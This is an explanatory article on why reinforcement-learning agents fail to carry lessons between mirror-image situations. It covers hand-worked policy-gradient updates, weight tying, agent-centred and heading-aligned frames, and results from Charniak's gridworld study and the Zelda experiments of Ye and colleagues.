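# Why a lesson learned on the right does not carry over to the left: symmetry in reinforcement learning

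## The agent, the two walls and the idea of symmetry

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by acting and receiving numerical rewards. An agent might, for example, move around a small grid of cells with walls along its edges. When it stands in a cell with a wall directly to its right and tries to step right, it stays where it is. After enough wasted moves, it stops trying. Later it reaches the opposite side of the grid, where a wall is directly to its left. In general, nothing it learned at the right-hand wall will stop it from trying to step left.

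One might hope that an agent that wastes a move by stepping right into the right-hand wall would also learn not to step left into the left-hand wall. It shouldn't learn to avoid stepping left beside the right-hand wall, where that move is possible and may well be the best one. People connect the two walls without noticing, but an ordinary learning algorithm does so only if its designer has arranged for it.

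Eugene Charniak (2020) gave the example in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, a study of how agents behave in states that could never have occurred during their training. He was prompted partly by a result from the Atari game Amidar. Researchers started the game with one enemy fewer than in training, a state no sequence of moves can produce, and some agents never left the starting point because they kept pushing against a neighbouring wall. In a simpler test, Charniak trained agents on between one and 16 small grids, then tested them on grids whose goal was somewhere no training goal had been. Redrawing each grid with the agent at its centre helped a great deal, since every right-hand wall then looks much the same, but he noted that it does not connect a wall on the right with a wall on the left.

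### The grid as a decision problem

Charniak's world is a 7-by-7 array whose outer ring is wall, leaving 25 open cells. The agent occupies one open cell and the goal another. The agent can move left, down, right or up. Every move succeeds unless a wall blocks it, in which case the agent stays where it is. An episode, or one run of the game, ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 moves. A pair such as (2, 5) gives a cell's row and column, counting from 0 at the top left, so the open cells run from (1, 1) to (5, 5).

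Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard vocabulary at length, and it fits this grid easily. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. Since the walls never move, the agent's cell and the goal's cell determine the state, which makes 25 × 24 = 600 states in which the game is still running. An action is one of the four moves. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, say 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else.

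The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and the usual measure of this is the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent is at (2, 5), against the right-hand wall, with the goal three moves away at (4, 4). If the agent goes straight to the goal, the return is 0.9² = 0.81. If it first bumps into the wall, the reward arrives one move later and the return drops to 0.9³ = 0.729. The bump has no penalty of its own and lowers the return only by delaying the reward.

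A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In Charniak's grid, every transition probability is 0 or 1.

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. For an agent at (2, 5) that plays perfectly after its first move, Q is 0.81 for left and down, 0.729 for right (the bump), and about 0.656 for up. Moving up is worse than the bump because the agent then has to undo the step.

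Learning methods differ in which of these quantities they estimate. A value-based method such as Q-learning estimates Q and then takes the action with the highest estimate. After each move, from s to s′ with reward r, it shifts its estimate a little towards what the move revealed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where η sets the size of the shift. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy itself, in whatever direction raises the expected return. REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method that Charniak settled on, makes each action that the agent took more or less probable according to the return that followed it.

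Charniak used nearly the same small network for both. It turns the picture of the grid into four numbers, one for each move. For Q-learning the four numbers are the estimates of Q. For REINFORCE they are logits, raw scores that can take any value, and a function named softmax converts them into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

where z_a is the logit of action a. Four equal logits give each move 25%. Logits of 0 for left, down and up and −2 for right give right about 4% and the others about 32% each, which is roughly how a policy looks once the agent has learned to leave the right-hand wall alone. Policy-gradient methods cope well with continuous actions, such as the force on a motor, though their estimates are noisy. Q-learning's habit of always taking the top-scoring move sent Charniak's agents into endless loops on unfamiliar grids.

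With either kind of method, what the agent learns at a wall applies to a single state-action pair. The definition of an MDP includes no notion of similarity between states, so the 600 states could be arbitrary labels. Anything that carries over from one wall to the other must come from outside that definition, and symmetry is the precise way to describe what should carry over.

### Left and right, then quarter turns

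A left-right mirror sends the cell in column c to column 6 − c and leaves the row unchanged. If the agent is at (2, 5) and the goal is at (4, 4), the mirror moves the agent to (2, 1) and the goal to (4, 2), and the wall on the agent's right becomes a wall on its left. The mirror also swaps the moves left and right, but leaves up and down unchanged. So "agent at (2, 5), step right" becomes "agent at (2, 1), step left", and in both cases the agent bumps into a wall.

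A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. Mirroring and the transformation that does nothing form a group of two, because mirroring twice restores the original. *Reflex* (Zhen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its method for simulated robots on this group.

Adding quarter turns to the mirror gives a larger group of eight transformations, the rotations and reflections of a square. A clockwise quarter turn of the grid sends (r, c) to (c, 6 − r), and it sends up to right, right to down, down to left and left to up. Four quarter turns bring everything back to where it started. The order of the transformations matters. For example, mirroring the grid and then turning it clockwise sends "up" to "right", but turning it before mirroring sends "up" to "left".

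The orbit of a state is the set of all states that the group can turn it into, and state-action pairs have orbits in the same way. Here is the whole orbit of the bump at the right-hand wall:

| Transformation | Agent | Goal | The bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 5) | (4, 4) | right |
| Quarter turn clockwise | (5, 4) | (4, 2) | down |
| Half turn | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | left |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | up |
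| Left-right mirror | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | left |
| Up-down mirror | (4, 5) | (2, 4) | right |
| Mirror in the falling diagonal | (5, 2) | (4, 4) | down |
| Mirror in the rising diagonal | (1, 4) | (2, 2) | up |

The agent is three moves from its goal in every row, and the last column always gives the move into the adjacent wall. Most of the 600 states belong to orbits of eight like this one. In the other 80, the agent and goal lie on the same mirror line, so one of the reflections changes nothing and the orbit has only four members. There are 85 orbits in total, so a person might see only 85 different situations, while an agent with no notion of symmetry treats all 600 states as different.

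Invariance is one of two properties that describe what it means to respect a group. Something is invariant if it stays the same when the scene is transformed. The best achievable value in this grid is invariant. For example, it is 0.81 at (2, 5) and stays 0.81 when the scene is mirrored or given a quarter turn. Action values are also invariant if the action changes with the state. The bump is worth 0.729 as "right" in the original scene, as "left" in the mirrored one and as "down" after the clockwise turn.

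A policy should behave differently. Suppose that at (2, 5) it goes down with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. In the mirrored scene it should go down with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, and after the clockwise turn it should go left with probability 0.6 and up with probability 0.4. A policy that does this is equivariant, meaning that its action changes with the scene. In symbols, with g for any transformation in the group,

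π(ga | gs) = π(a | s).

van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, give the general definition. A function is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as applying a matching transformation to its output. Invariance is then the special case in which the matching transformation does nothing.

Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* that an equivariant policy has invariant values, and that always taking the best action according to an invariant Q gives an equivariant policy, provided the agent chooses evenly among tied actions. Both results assume that the task has the symmetry, meaning that the paired change of states and actions leaves rewards and transition probabilities unchanged.

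Zhen and colleagues prove that symmetric tasks have at least one equivariant optimal policy, but an optimal policy need not be equivariant. An agent that always goes down first in the original scene and right first in the mirrored one reaches the goal in three moves both times, so its policy is optimal but not equivariant. Requiring equivariance therefore does not lower the best possible return in such a task, though it may rule out some other optimal policies.

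### Changing the picture without changing the action

The easiest mistake is to transform the state and forget the action. After its bump, the agent stores the record "agent at (2, 5), action right, reward 0, agent still at (2, 5)". A designer who wants the lesson to cover the left-hand wall might flip the pictures and add the flipped copy to the training data. If the designer flips only the pictures, the copy becomes "agent at (2, 1), action right, reward 0, agent still at (2, 1)". This never happens, because column 2 is open, and with the goal at (4, 2) stepping right is one of the two best moves. The agent would learn to avoid a good move and would learn nothing about the bad one, stepping left into the wall. Flipping the action to left as well makes the copy correct and gives the agent the lesson the designer wanted.

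Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) warn in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that flipping the observation swaps the rewards for left and right, which gives the agent a misleading signal. This problem rarely comes up in image classification, because a flipped picture of a cat is still labelled "cat". Their method penalises a policy for giving different action probabilities for an image and an altered copy of it. This works for crops and colour changes, which give the agent no reason to move differently. With a left-right flip, the same penalty would push the agent to take the same action at the left-hand wall as at the right-hand one. Flips and rotations were among the eight alterations they tried, and they relied on automatic selection to find which alteration suited which game.

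Recolouring and mirroring both turn one state into another that should have the same value, but mirroring also swaps the actions left and right. Sliding the whole scene sideways, walls included, leaves the actions unchanged, as recolouring does. Centring the picture on the agent can therefore carry a lesson from one place along a wall to another, but not from the right-hand wall to the left-hand one.

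How an action should change under mirroring depends on the kind of action. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) studies agents that find their way through buildings, and its mirroring method is inspired by architects, who often prepare mirror-image versions of a floor plan. Each training example contains two successive camera images, the action taken between them, and the resulting change in position and heading. The mirrored copy flips both images, swaps "turn left" and "turn right", leaves "move forward" unchanged, and reverses the signs of the sideways displacement and the turning angle. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart must keep a pole upright, the action is a force. Zhen and colleagues reverse its sign, along with the signs of the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's velocity.

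Robot arms also face the two-walls problem, and their training data takes more work to collect. *MirrorDuo* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies arms that learn by imitating demonstrations, which people have to collect, often from only one side of the table. The method mirrors the camera images, the arm's own pose and the commanded motion together, and leaves the command to open or close the gripper unchanged. In simulation, one arm learned a task named Square from 200 one-sided demonstrations mixed with mirrored copies, plus two measures that made its vision more robust. It succeeded 95% of the time on the side it had seen and 93% on the other. On a second task, Coffee, success on the unseen side reached only about a third, so pairing images and actions correctly is not always enough.

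Anyone building an agent therefore has to decide which transformations should make no difference to it, once the actions change to match, and how to enforce this. In Charniak's bare grid, all eight transformations qualify. If a wind sometimes pushes the agent to the right, the up-down mirror still holds, but the left-right mirror and all the turns do not. To enforce the chosen symmetries, the builder can train the agent on transformed copies, penalise asymmetric behaviour, build the symmetry into the network, or turn every scene to one standard pose before the policy receives it.

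## What one bad move at a wall teaches

A lesson learned at one wall affects what the agent does at another only if it changes weights that the agent also uses there. We can check this by hand in a small agent that sees only four flags: wall left, wall right, wall up and wall down. A flag is 1 if there is a wall directly on that side and 0 otherwise. The agent computes the logit of each move by adding up the weights of the flags that are on. There are sixteen weights, one for each pairing of a flag with a move. They all start at zero, so softmax gives every move a probability of 0.25.

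### One update by hand

The agent stands against a right-hand wall, steps right and bumps. Suppose the learning signal for this move is −1. REINFORCE then changes the weight from flag f to move b by

Δw(b, f) = η · G · x_f · (1[b = a] − π(b | s))

Here a is the move the agent made, x_f is the value of the flag, G is the return and η is the step size, which is 1. The term 1[b = a] equals 1 for the move the agent made and 0 for the others, so the bracket is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for right and −0.25 for each of the other moves. Only "wall right" is on, so only its four weights change. Because the return is −1, the weight for right falls by 0.75 and each of the other three rises by 0.25.

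| Move | Change in the weight from "wall right" | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.109 |
| left | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.297 |
| up | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.297 |
| down | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.297 |

The new probability of stepping right is e^(−0.75) / (e^(−0.75) + 3e^(0.25)), or 1 / (1 + 3e), which is about 0.109. At a left-hand wall, only "wall left" is on. Its weights are still zero, so the agent still steps left into that wall with probability 0.25.

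The same formula gives the effect of the update on any other state s′. The logit of move b there changes by

Δz(b | s′) = η · G · (1[b = a] − π(b | s)) · x(s)·x(s′)

where x(s)·x(s′) is the overlap, which for flags is just the number that are on in both states. The overlap between the two walls is zero, so nothing carries over. *Interference* is the name that *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives to the effect of an update at one state on the agent's predictions at others, and the paper treats some interference as a necessary condition for generalising at all.

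Overlap alone isn't sufficient, though. In the formula, it controls only how strongly the lesson carries over, while the bracket still refers to the move the agent made. More overlap can make the agent learn "step right less often" more strongly at the left-hand wall, but it can't turn that lesson into "step left less often".

### What the penalty leaves open

The update also doesn't show which move would have been better. Suppose the agent was at (2, 5) with the goal at (4, 4), where, as before, left and down are the best moves and up is worse than the bump. The probabilities of all three rise to 0.297, because softmax probabilities must add up to 1 and the signal doesn't distinguish between the moves the agent didn't make. When the policy isn't uniform, the other moves that were already more likely gain the most probability, whether or not they are good.

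The same arithmetic applies when language models are trained on questions with checkable answers. *F-GRPO* (2026) works through the terms and finds that when sampled wrong answers lose probability, normalisation passes it on to every other answer, including correct ones the model did not produce. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) measured the effect and found that training only on wrong answers kept the model's choices varied, while training only on correct ones quickly narrowed them.

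The formula uses −1 instead of the actual return for the bump at (2, 5), which was 0.729, because that positive return would raise the probability of stepping right from 0.25 to 0.409. A step left, with a return of 0.81, would raise the probability of stepping left to 0.428. With these returns, the agent learns to avoid the wall only because better moves gain slightly more, and the difference takes many episodes to show.

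Designers therefore often subtract a baseline, a typical return for the state. The four moves at (2, 5) have an average return of 0.751, so the signal becomes −0.022 for the bump and +0.059 for the step left. The −1 above is the same kind of signal, enlarged to make the effect of one update visible.

The height of the baseline matters too. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared two baselines with equally noisy updates on a task with three actions, whose rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0. With the lower baseline, most signals were positive, so the agent usually reinforced whatever it had just done, and some of the 15 runs settled on the action with reward 0.7. With the higher one, the agent more often made its last action less likely, and all 15 runs ended at the best action, though sometimes slowly. The paper used a rescaled form of the policy gradient but found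 similar behaviour with the ordinary one. A penalty doesn't identify a better move, but it has some use because it keeps the agent trying others.

### An input that is always on

Most networks also have a bias, equivalent to an input that is 1 in every state. If we add a bias to the four flags and repeat the bump, its weights change by the same amounts as those from "wall right", −0.75 for right and +0.25 for each other move. At the right-hand wall the two changes add up, and the probability of stepping right falls to 0.043.

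At the left-hand wall the flag weights are still zero, but the always-on input is on there as well, so the update changes the agent's behavior there too. The probability of stepping right, a good move at that wall, falls to 0.109, and the probability of stepping left into the wall rises from 0.25 to 0.297. Bumping into the right-hand wall has made the agent more likely to bump into the left-hand one.

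More experience fixes this but has a side effect. Suppose the agent now bumps into the left-hand wall and receives another −1. Its probability of stepping left there drops to 0.057, and its probability of stepping right at the right-hand wall is still only 0.045. But on open floor, where no move is blocked, it now goes up or down 75% of the time. It has partly learned to avoid moving sideways anywhere, not just into side walls.

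Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, isolated the effect of a shared bias in an even smaller problem. There are two situations and two actions, and the reward is 1 when the action matches the situation. Each situation has its own weights, but both share a bias on each action. The researchers measured interference as the cosine of the angle between the learning directions for the two situations, where 0 means the lessons are independent and a negative number means each undoes part of the other. The cosine was −1/2 whatever the current weights. Without the shared bias, it is 0.

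In their problem, learning one situation first can stall learning in the other for a long time. An agent that favours the first action seldom tries the second, so it seldom collects the reward that would correct it. The same interference caused no such stalls when they trained the policy by supervised learning, where the correct action is given every time. With eight situations, the reinforcement learning agent stalled several times, and each stall was exponentially longer than the last. The grid agent's case is milder, since it has four moves to choose from and penalties that push it off bad ones. But the cause is the same, and a designer who includes a bias by default introduces this interference unintentionally.

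### Tying the mirrored weights

For the lesson to carry over to the left with the correct sign, the agent has to use the same weight for "step right when there is a wall on the right" and "step left when there is a wall on the left". Weight tying does this. It also equates the weight from "wall right" to "step left" with the weight from "wall left" to "step right", and does the same for the remaining mirror-image pairs, which leaves ten free weights out of sixteen. Bumping into the right-hand wall now changes the shared weight by −0.75, and the probability of stepping left at a left-hand wall falls to 0.109, although the agent has never been there.

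Here are the four cases side by side, each after a single bump at the right-hand wall:

| Agent | Step right at a right-hand wall | Step left at a left-hand wall | Step right on open floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four flags | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Four flags and an always-on input | 0.043 | 0.297 | 0.109 |
| Four flags, mirrored weights tied | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.250 |
| Always-on input, mirrored weights tied | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.160 |

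In the last row, the mirror forces the always-on input to have equal weights for left and right, so the wrong-sign transfer is gone. The agent still learns an unwarranted preference for up and down. Tying all four directions would remove that too, because the always-on input would then add the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

### The same wall from two places

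An agent with wall flags has an easy job because its designer has told it which sides are blocked. Charniak's agent sees the whole room and has to learn which parts matter. His network flattens the 7-by-7 board row by row into a list of 49 inputs, then multiplies the list by one matrix of weights to get four logits. The network has no other layers, apart from a small trainable code for each kind of object (space, wall, agent or goal).

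He compares two positions beside the left-hand wall, (2, 1) and (4, 1). In the absolute frame, the agent appears at input 15 in the first and input 29 in the second. When it learns not to step left from (2, 1), the only weight for its own position that changes is the one at input 15, and it doesn't use that weight at (4, 1). He concludes that little or nothing carries over.

Centring the view gives an 11-by-11 picture, large enough to show the whole room wherever the agent stands. The agent is now always at input 60, and in both positions the wall next to it is at input 59. An update in one position therefore changes weights that the agent uses in the other. The price is a longer list, with 121 inputs instead of 49. (He puts the growth at nearly a factor of four, which holds for large rooms. For this one it is about two and a half.)

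The example with the bias shows something his account leaves out. Input 60 holds the agent in every state, whether at a wall or on open floor, so it can't encode anything specific to walls. The useful input is 59, which holds a wall only when there is one on the agent's left. In the absolute frame, the wall inputs are also always on. The ring of walls has 24 cells that never move, so 24 inputs are the same in every state and each acts as a bias.

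We can calculate how much this matters. Each object in each cell is one input, empty cells contribute nothing, and the goal stays at (4, 4). A picture then has 26 active inputs, 24 for the walls and one each for the agent and the goal. The agent bumps into the wall on its left at (2, 1) and receives a signal of −1. We scale the step size so that the update has the same effect at (2, 1) as in the worked example. The table gives the number of inputs each position shares with (2, 1) and the probability of stepping left from that position after the update.

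| Agent's position | Shared inputs, absolute frame | Step left | Shared inputs, agent-centred frame | Step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), where it bumped | 26 | 0.109 | 26 | 0.109 |
| (4, 1), same wall | 25 | 0.113 | 11 | 0.179 |
| (3, 3), open floor | 25 | 0.113 | 3 | 0.229 |
| (2, 5), opposite wall | 25 | 0.113 | 7 | 0.203 |

In the absolute frame, the lesson carries over to (4, 1) only because the update reduces stepping left equally in every cell. At the opposite wall, the probability of stepping right into the wall rises to 0.296. Centring makes the update more selective, so it has more effect further along the same wall than on open floor or at the opposite side. It still has the wrong sign at (2, 5), where the probability of bumping rises to 0.266.

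These figures are for one update from a blank start. Over many games the agent bumps into all four walls, the changes to the always-on inputs partly cancel, and the weight at input 59 builds up. A centred agent can then learn to stop bumping into the left-hand wall wherever it stands along it. It still has to learn the weight for a wall on the right, at input 61, separately.

### Charniak's experiment

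Each game in his experiment pairs a starting cell with a goal cell. He trained each agent on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 games and tested it on 10 others with new goals. He repeated this 20 times with fresh games and reported the mean, so every figure below averages 200 test games. Training lasted 200 rounds. In each round the agent played 32 times, and these plays replaced the oldest in a store of 228.

Completion is the share of test games in which the agent reached the goal:

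| Training games | Q-learning, absolute frame | REINFORCE, absolute frame | REINFORCE, agent-centred | REINFORCE, agent-centred, symmetry built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5% | 28% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 | 7% | 24% | 93% | 100% |
| 4 | 9% | 26% | 88% | 97% |
| 2 | 5% | 20% | 62% | 91% |
| 1 | 7% | 18% | 35% | 89% |

He also measured how much of the policy's probability went to "trivially wrong" moves, meaning those that one can tell are bad from the four cells around the agent. A move into a wall is trivially wrong, and if the goal is in an adjacent cell, so is every move except the one that reaches it. He puts the figure for an untrained policy at about 22%. Training with REINFORCE in the absolute frame reduced it only to between 12% and 18%. With centring it fell to between 3% and 16%, and with symmetry built in, to between 0% and 3%.

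The Q-learning agents had solved 72% to 100% of their training games but failed almost all the test games, nearly always because they got stuck in a loop. In one case the top-scoring move was up at (3, 4) and down at (2, 4), so the agent went back and forth until time ran out. Q-learning differs from REINFORCE both in what it estimates and in always taking the top-scoring move, so this column mixes the two effects. Choosing moves at random in proportion to their estimated quality helped Q-learning a great deal, but the method behaved oddly in ways he couldn't diagnose, and he set it aside. The comparison is better evidence against always taking the top-scoring move in unfamiliar states than against Q-learning itself.

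The learning method is the same in the other three columns, where goals probably explain more of the difference than walls do. In the absolute frame, each cell of the room has its own weights for "the goal is here". If no training goal ever stood in a cell, those weights are untrained, so a test goal there hardly affects the agent's moves. He noticed this symptom himself when an agent trained on one goal kept heading for that goal wherever the new one was.

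In the agent-centred frame, the weights are tied to the goal's offset from the agent, such as "two up and one left". The room allows 80 offsets, and a single training game can show the agent up to 24 of them, one for each cell it might visit. A test goal in a new cell is therefore often at an offset the agent has already seen. This is consistent with completion rising from 35% with one training game to about 90% with eight.

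Turning and mirroring the room reduces the 80 offsets further, to 14 kinds. In one game, the agent can encounter all 14 if the goal is in a corner, and 5 if it is in the centre. That would explain the table's 89% completion after training on a single game.

### The quarter and the eighth

Charniak built the symmetry into the network's weights. An ordinary convolution slides one small set of weights, called a kernel, across a picture, so the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Charniak's version rotates the kernel instead. He centres the picture on the agent and cuts it along its diagonals into four triangles, one for each direction of movement. The kernel covers one triangle, and the network applies it to each triangle in turn.

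The paper doesn't specify how the four results become four logits, but the natural reading is that each triangle supplies the logit of the move that points into it. All four moves then share a single weight for "a wall in the next cell". If the agent makes the same bump into the right-hand wall with this network, that weight falls by 0.75. Counting only this change, the probability of stepping right at the right-hand wall drops from 0.25 to 0.136, and so do the probabilities of stepping left at a left-hand wall, down at the bottom one and up at the top one. The agent's own cell, the input that was always on, lies at the tip of every triangle, so it adds the same amount to all four logits and the wrong-sign transfer through that input disappears.

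For mirror symmetry, he halves the triangle along its middle line, so the kernel covers an eighth of the picture, and flips the kernel to cover the triangle's other half. A goal to the right and slightly above the agent then has the same effect on stepping right as one to the right and slightly below.

The quarter kernel already connects the two walls, since a half turn takes a wall on the right to a wall on the left. The eighth kernel adds only the sharing between the two sides of each triangle. We don't know how much this sharing contributed, because he reports results for rotation and mirroring together but not for rotation alone. He also didn't try symmetry without centring, or training on rotated copies of the games.

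### How far the numbers go

Some percentages in the text of his paper disagree with the tables. As training shrinks from 16 games to one, REINFORCE in the absolute frame falls from 32% to 10% in the text but from 28% to 18% in the table. In the agent-centred frame, it falls from 84% to 24% in the text and from 90% to 35% in the table. For Q-learning on 16 training games, the text gives 77% and the table 72%. The figures above come from the tables. The methods rank in the same order either way and the gaps are wide, but he gives no measure of spread between the 20 runs, so small differences such as 90% against 93% can't be relied on.

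None of the measurements directly tests whether a lesson learned at the right-hand wall carries over to the left. The trivially-wrong score pools all four walls and the adjacent goals, so a low score could come from an agent that transfers lessons between walls or from one that learned each wall separately. To tell these apart, one would have to let an agent bump only into the right-hand wall during training and then observe it at the left-hand one. The worked update predicts the result for a linear policy with tied weights, but not for a larger network, which might find some of the regularity by itself.

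The room is also about as easy a case for symmetry as one could design, since all eight transformations hold exactly. Even there, the trained policies had difficulty when two moves were equally good, putting most of their probability on one of them. Charniak deliberately chose a simple world to make failures easy to diagnose. His results are good evidence that, at least for a linear policy, the choice of inputs and shared weights can matter more than the amount of training. They give little indication of how large the gain would be in a room with furniture, or with a camera in place of a map.

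## Choosing the agent's point of view

Centring the picture on the agent, as Charniak did, still does not make the network apply what it learns about the right-hand wall to the left-hand one. A designer can also rotate the picture so that the agent always faces the same way, or crop it to the agent's surroundings. Each change makes more situations look alike to the network, so it applies what it learns in one to more of the others, whether that helps or hurts.

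### Four views of one room

To compare the views, suppose Charniak's agent faces up, down, left or right, and can move forward, turn left or turn right. The room now has 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 states, one for each combination of the agent's cell, the goal's cell and the agent's heading. The table shows how many different pictures of these states each view produces.

| View | Different pictures | Which lessons carry over automatically |
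|---|---|---|
| Absolute frame, whole room | 2,400 | None |
| Agent-centred frame, whole room | 2,400 | In part, between places |
| Heading-aligned frame, whole room | 600 | In part between places, fully between quarter turns |
| Heading-aligned frame, only the eight cells around the agent | 49 | Fully between places that look alike close up, and between quarter turns |

Centring the picture on the agent makes pictures from different places overlap more usefully, but it doesn't reduce the number of distinct pictures, because the walls still show where the agent is. On an endless floor with no walls, pictures taken in different places would be identical and the lesson would carry over completely.

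The heading-aligned frame also measures everything from the agent, but along the agent's own axes. Let x run to the right and y upwards, with the agent at (xₐ, yₐ) and its heading at an angle θ, measured anticlockwise from the x direction. An object at (x, y) then has the coordinates

ahead = (x − xₐ) cos θ + (y − yₐ) sin θ

left = −(x − xₐ) sin θ + (y − yₐ) cos θ

If the whole scene rotates, θ rotates with it and both numbers stay the same. If the agent still moves by compass directions, the designer also has to rotate the chosen move back before the game carries it out. An agent that moves by "forward" and "turn left" doesn't need this step.

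This frame solves the two-wall problem as Charniak posed it. An agent with a heading can bump only by moving forward into a wall, and that looks the same at all four walls except for the more distant cells. An agent that bumps into the right wall once therefore learns not to bump into the left one. But the problem of left and right returns as soon as the agent has to turn.

### Why left and right turns stay separate

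Suppose the agent is at (3, 3), facing up, with the goal at (1, 2). The goal is two cells ahead and one to the left. Rotating the room by 180 degrees leaves the agent at (3, 3), now facing down, and moves the goal to (5, 4), which is again two cells ahead and one to the left. The agent's view is unchanged, so the same action is correct. Mirroring the original room left to right leaves the agent facing up and moves the goal to (1, 4), which is two cells ahead and one to the right. This is a different input, and the agent needs to turn the opposite way.

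No choice of heading makes a lesson learned on the right carry over to the left. The agent's left is a quarter turn anticlockwise from the direction it faces. Rotating the scene turns both directions together, so an object on the agent's left stays on its left. Mirroring the scene changes anticlockwise to clockwise, so the object ends up on the agent's right. Every rotation matrix has determinant 1 and every reflection matrix has determinant −1, so no combination of rotations can produce a reflection.

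The effect of a rotation on the agent's moves also depends on the point of view. With compass moves, a half turn changes "step left" into "step right", which is why Charniak's rotating kernel could connect the two walls. With body-relative moves, "turn left" stays "turn left" after any rotation, and only a mirror reflection swaps it with "turn right".

We can repeat the update from the wall example by hand. The agent has three moves, each with probability 1/3, and two flags, "goal on the left" and "goal on the right". With the goal on its left, it turns right and receives a signal of −1, which lowers its probability of turning right in that situation to 1/(1 + 2e), or about 0.155. Its probability of making the matching mistake, turning left with the goal on its right, is still 1/3, so the agent has to learn each turn from separate experience.

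Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two scenes that differ only by a shift and a rotation give identical heading-aligned inputs. Their proof covers only rotations with determinant 1, so it excludes mirrored scenes. *Symmetries Here and There, Combined Everywhere* (2026) reports a similar limit in a trained robot. A policy with rotational symmetry built in could reproduce its letter-shaped movements at new angles but failed when the task mirrored the robot's body. It succeeded once its designers built in mirror symmetry too.

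CartPole is an even simpler case. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) describes a policy that, after ordinary training, immediately swings the pole up when it starts flat on the right. When the pole starts flat on the left, the policy first lets it swing over to the other side, which lowers its reward. The cart moves along a line and has no heading, so a better choice of frame couldn't have helped.

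A designer can still remove the difference by flipping some of the pictures and swapping the turns to match, a form of canonicalisation, but this reflection is a separate step from choosing the frame. The same problem arises when people pool data from different robots. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, says a dataset should specify the handedness of its coordinate system. If two laboratories' axes differ only in that one's sideways axis points left and the other's points right, no rotation will reconcile them.

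### Simple Zelda

Ye, Khalifa and colleagues compared these views on small arcade games in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020). At the time, agents that learned a game from a fixed overhead picture usually failed on new levels of it, while agents in first-person games such as Doom seemed to cope better. The researchers suspected that the point of view was part of the reason.

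They trained their agents with A2C, a policy-gradient method that also learns the value of each state and uses it as a baseline. The network was small, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and training took 200 to 400 million frames. They tested centring the picture on the agent, turning it so that the agent faced up, and cropping it. Cropping always includes centring, so there were six combinations, counting the unchanged picture, and they trained three agents with each.

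In Simple Zelda, their cleanest test, the agent starts in the middle of a map without inner walls or enemies and has to fetch a key and then reach a door. The key and the door were both to the left of the agent in all 1,190 training levels and both to the right in all 1,190 test levels.

In early trials the agents won nearly every training level and almost no test levels. Replays showed that they had memorised going left. This happened even when the picture was centred, turned and cropped, although an agent with that view shouldn't have been able to tell which way left was. The agent's own image still revealed the direction, because the game draws its character differently for each direction it faces, and turning the whole picture leaves those differences in place. A character drawn facing left and then turned to face up has different pixels from one drawn facing up. The network learned to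 work out the compass direction from those pixels.

Ye and colleagues fixed this by replacing the character with a plain coloured square. They also started each game with the agent facing a random direction, so that it couldn't memorise an opening sequence. Replacing all the other objects with squares didn't help further. The results below include both fixes. Each cell gives the percentages of training and test levels won, in that order.

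| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Boulderdash | Discrete Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 100 / 0 | 76.7 / 0.4 | 19.0 / 0 | 87.7 / 49.0 |
| Turned | 100 / 70.5 | 81.0 / 1.1 | 12.3 / 0.1 | 29.5 / 1.5 |
| Centred | 100 / 3.8 | 78.7 / 1.0 | 30.0 / 0.2 | 87.0 / 86.1 |
| Centred and turned | 100 / 49.0 | 75.0 / 0.9 | 28.3 / 0 | 74.0 / 55.1 |
| Centred and cropped | 100 / 14.9 | 66.7 / 5.2 | 8.3 / 0.8 | 95.7 / 90.7 |
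| Centred, turned and cropped | 99.9 / 62.9 | 65.7 / 22.0 | 10.7 / 1.0 | 85.5 / 86.4 |

In Simple Zelda, the agents without turned pictures won at most 15% of the test levels, and those with them won between 49% and 71%. A half turn takes left to right, so this gain does not show that the agents applied what they learned about the left to the right. There are 35 × 34 = 1,190 ways to place a key and a door in 35 cells, so the training levels appear to include every arrangement on the left, and a half turn takes each of them to a test level. The agent also started facing a random way, so a key on the left of the map could be ahead of it, behind it or on either side, and it practised turning both ways during training. Its success is evidence for sharing between rotations, but not for sharing between mirror images. Testing that would require training an agent only on levels in which it never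 needs a right turn.

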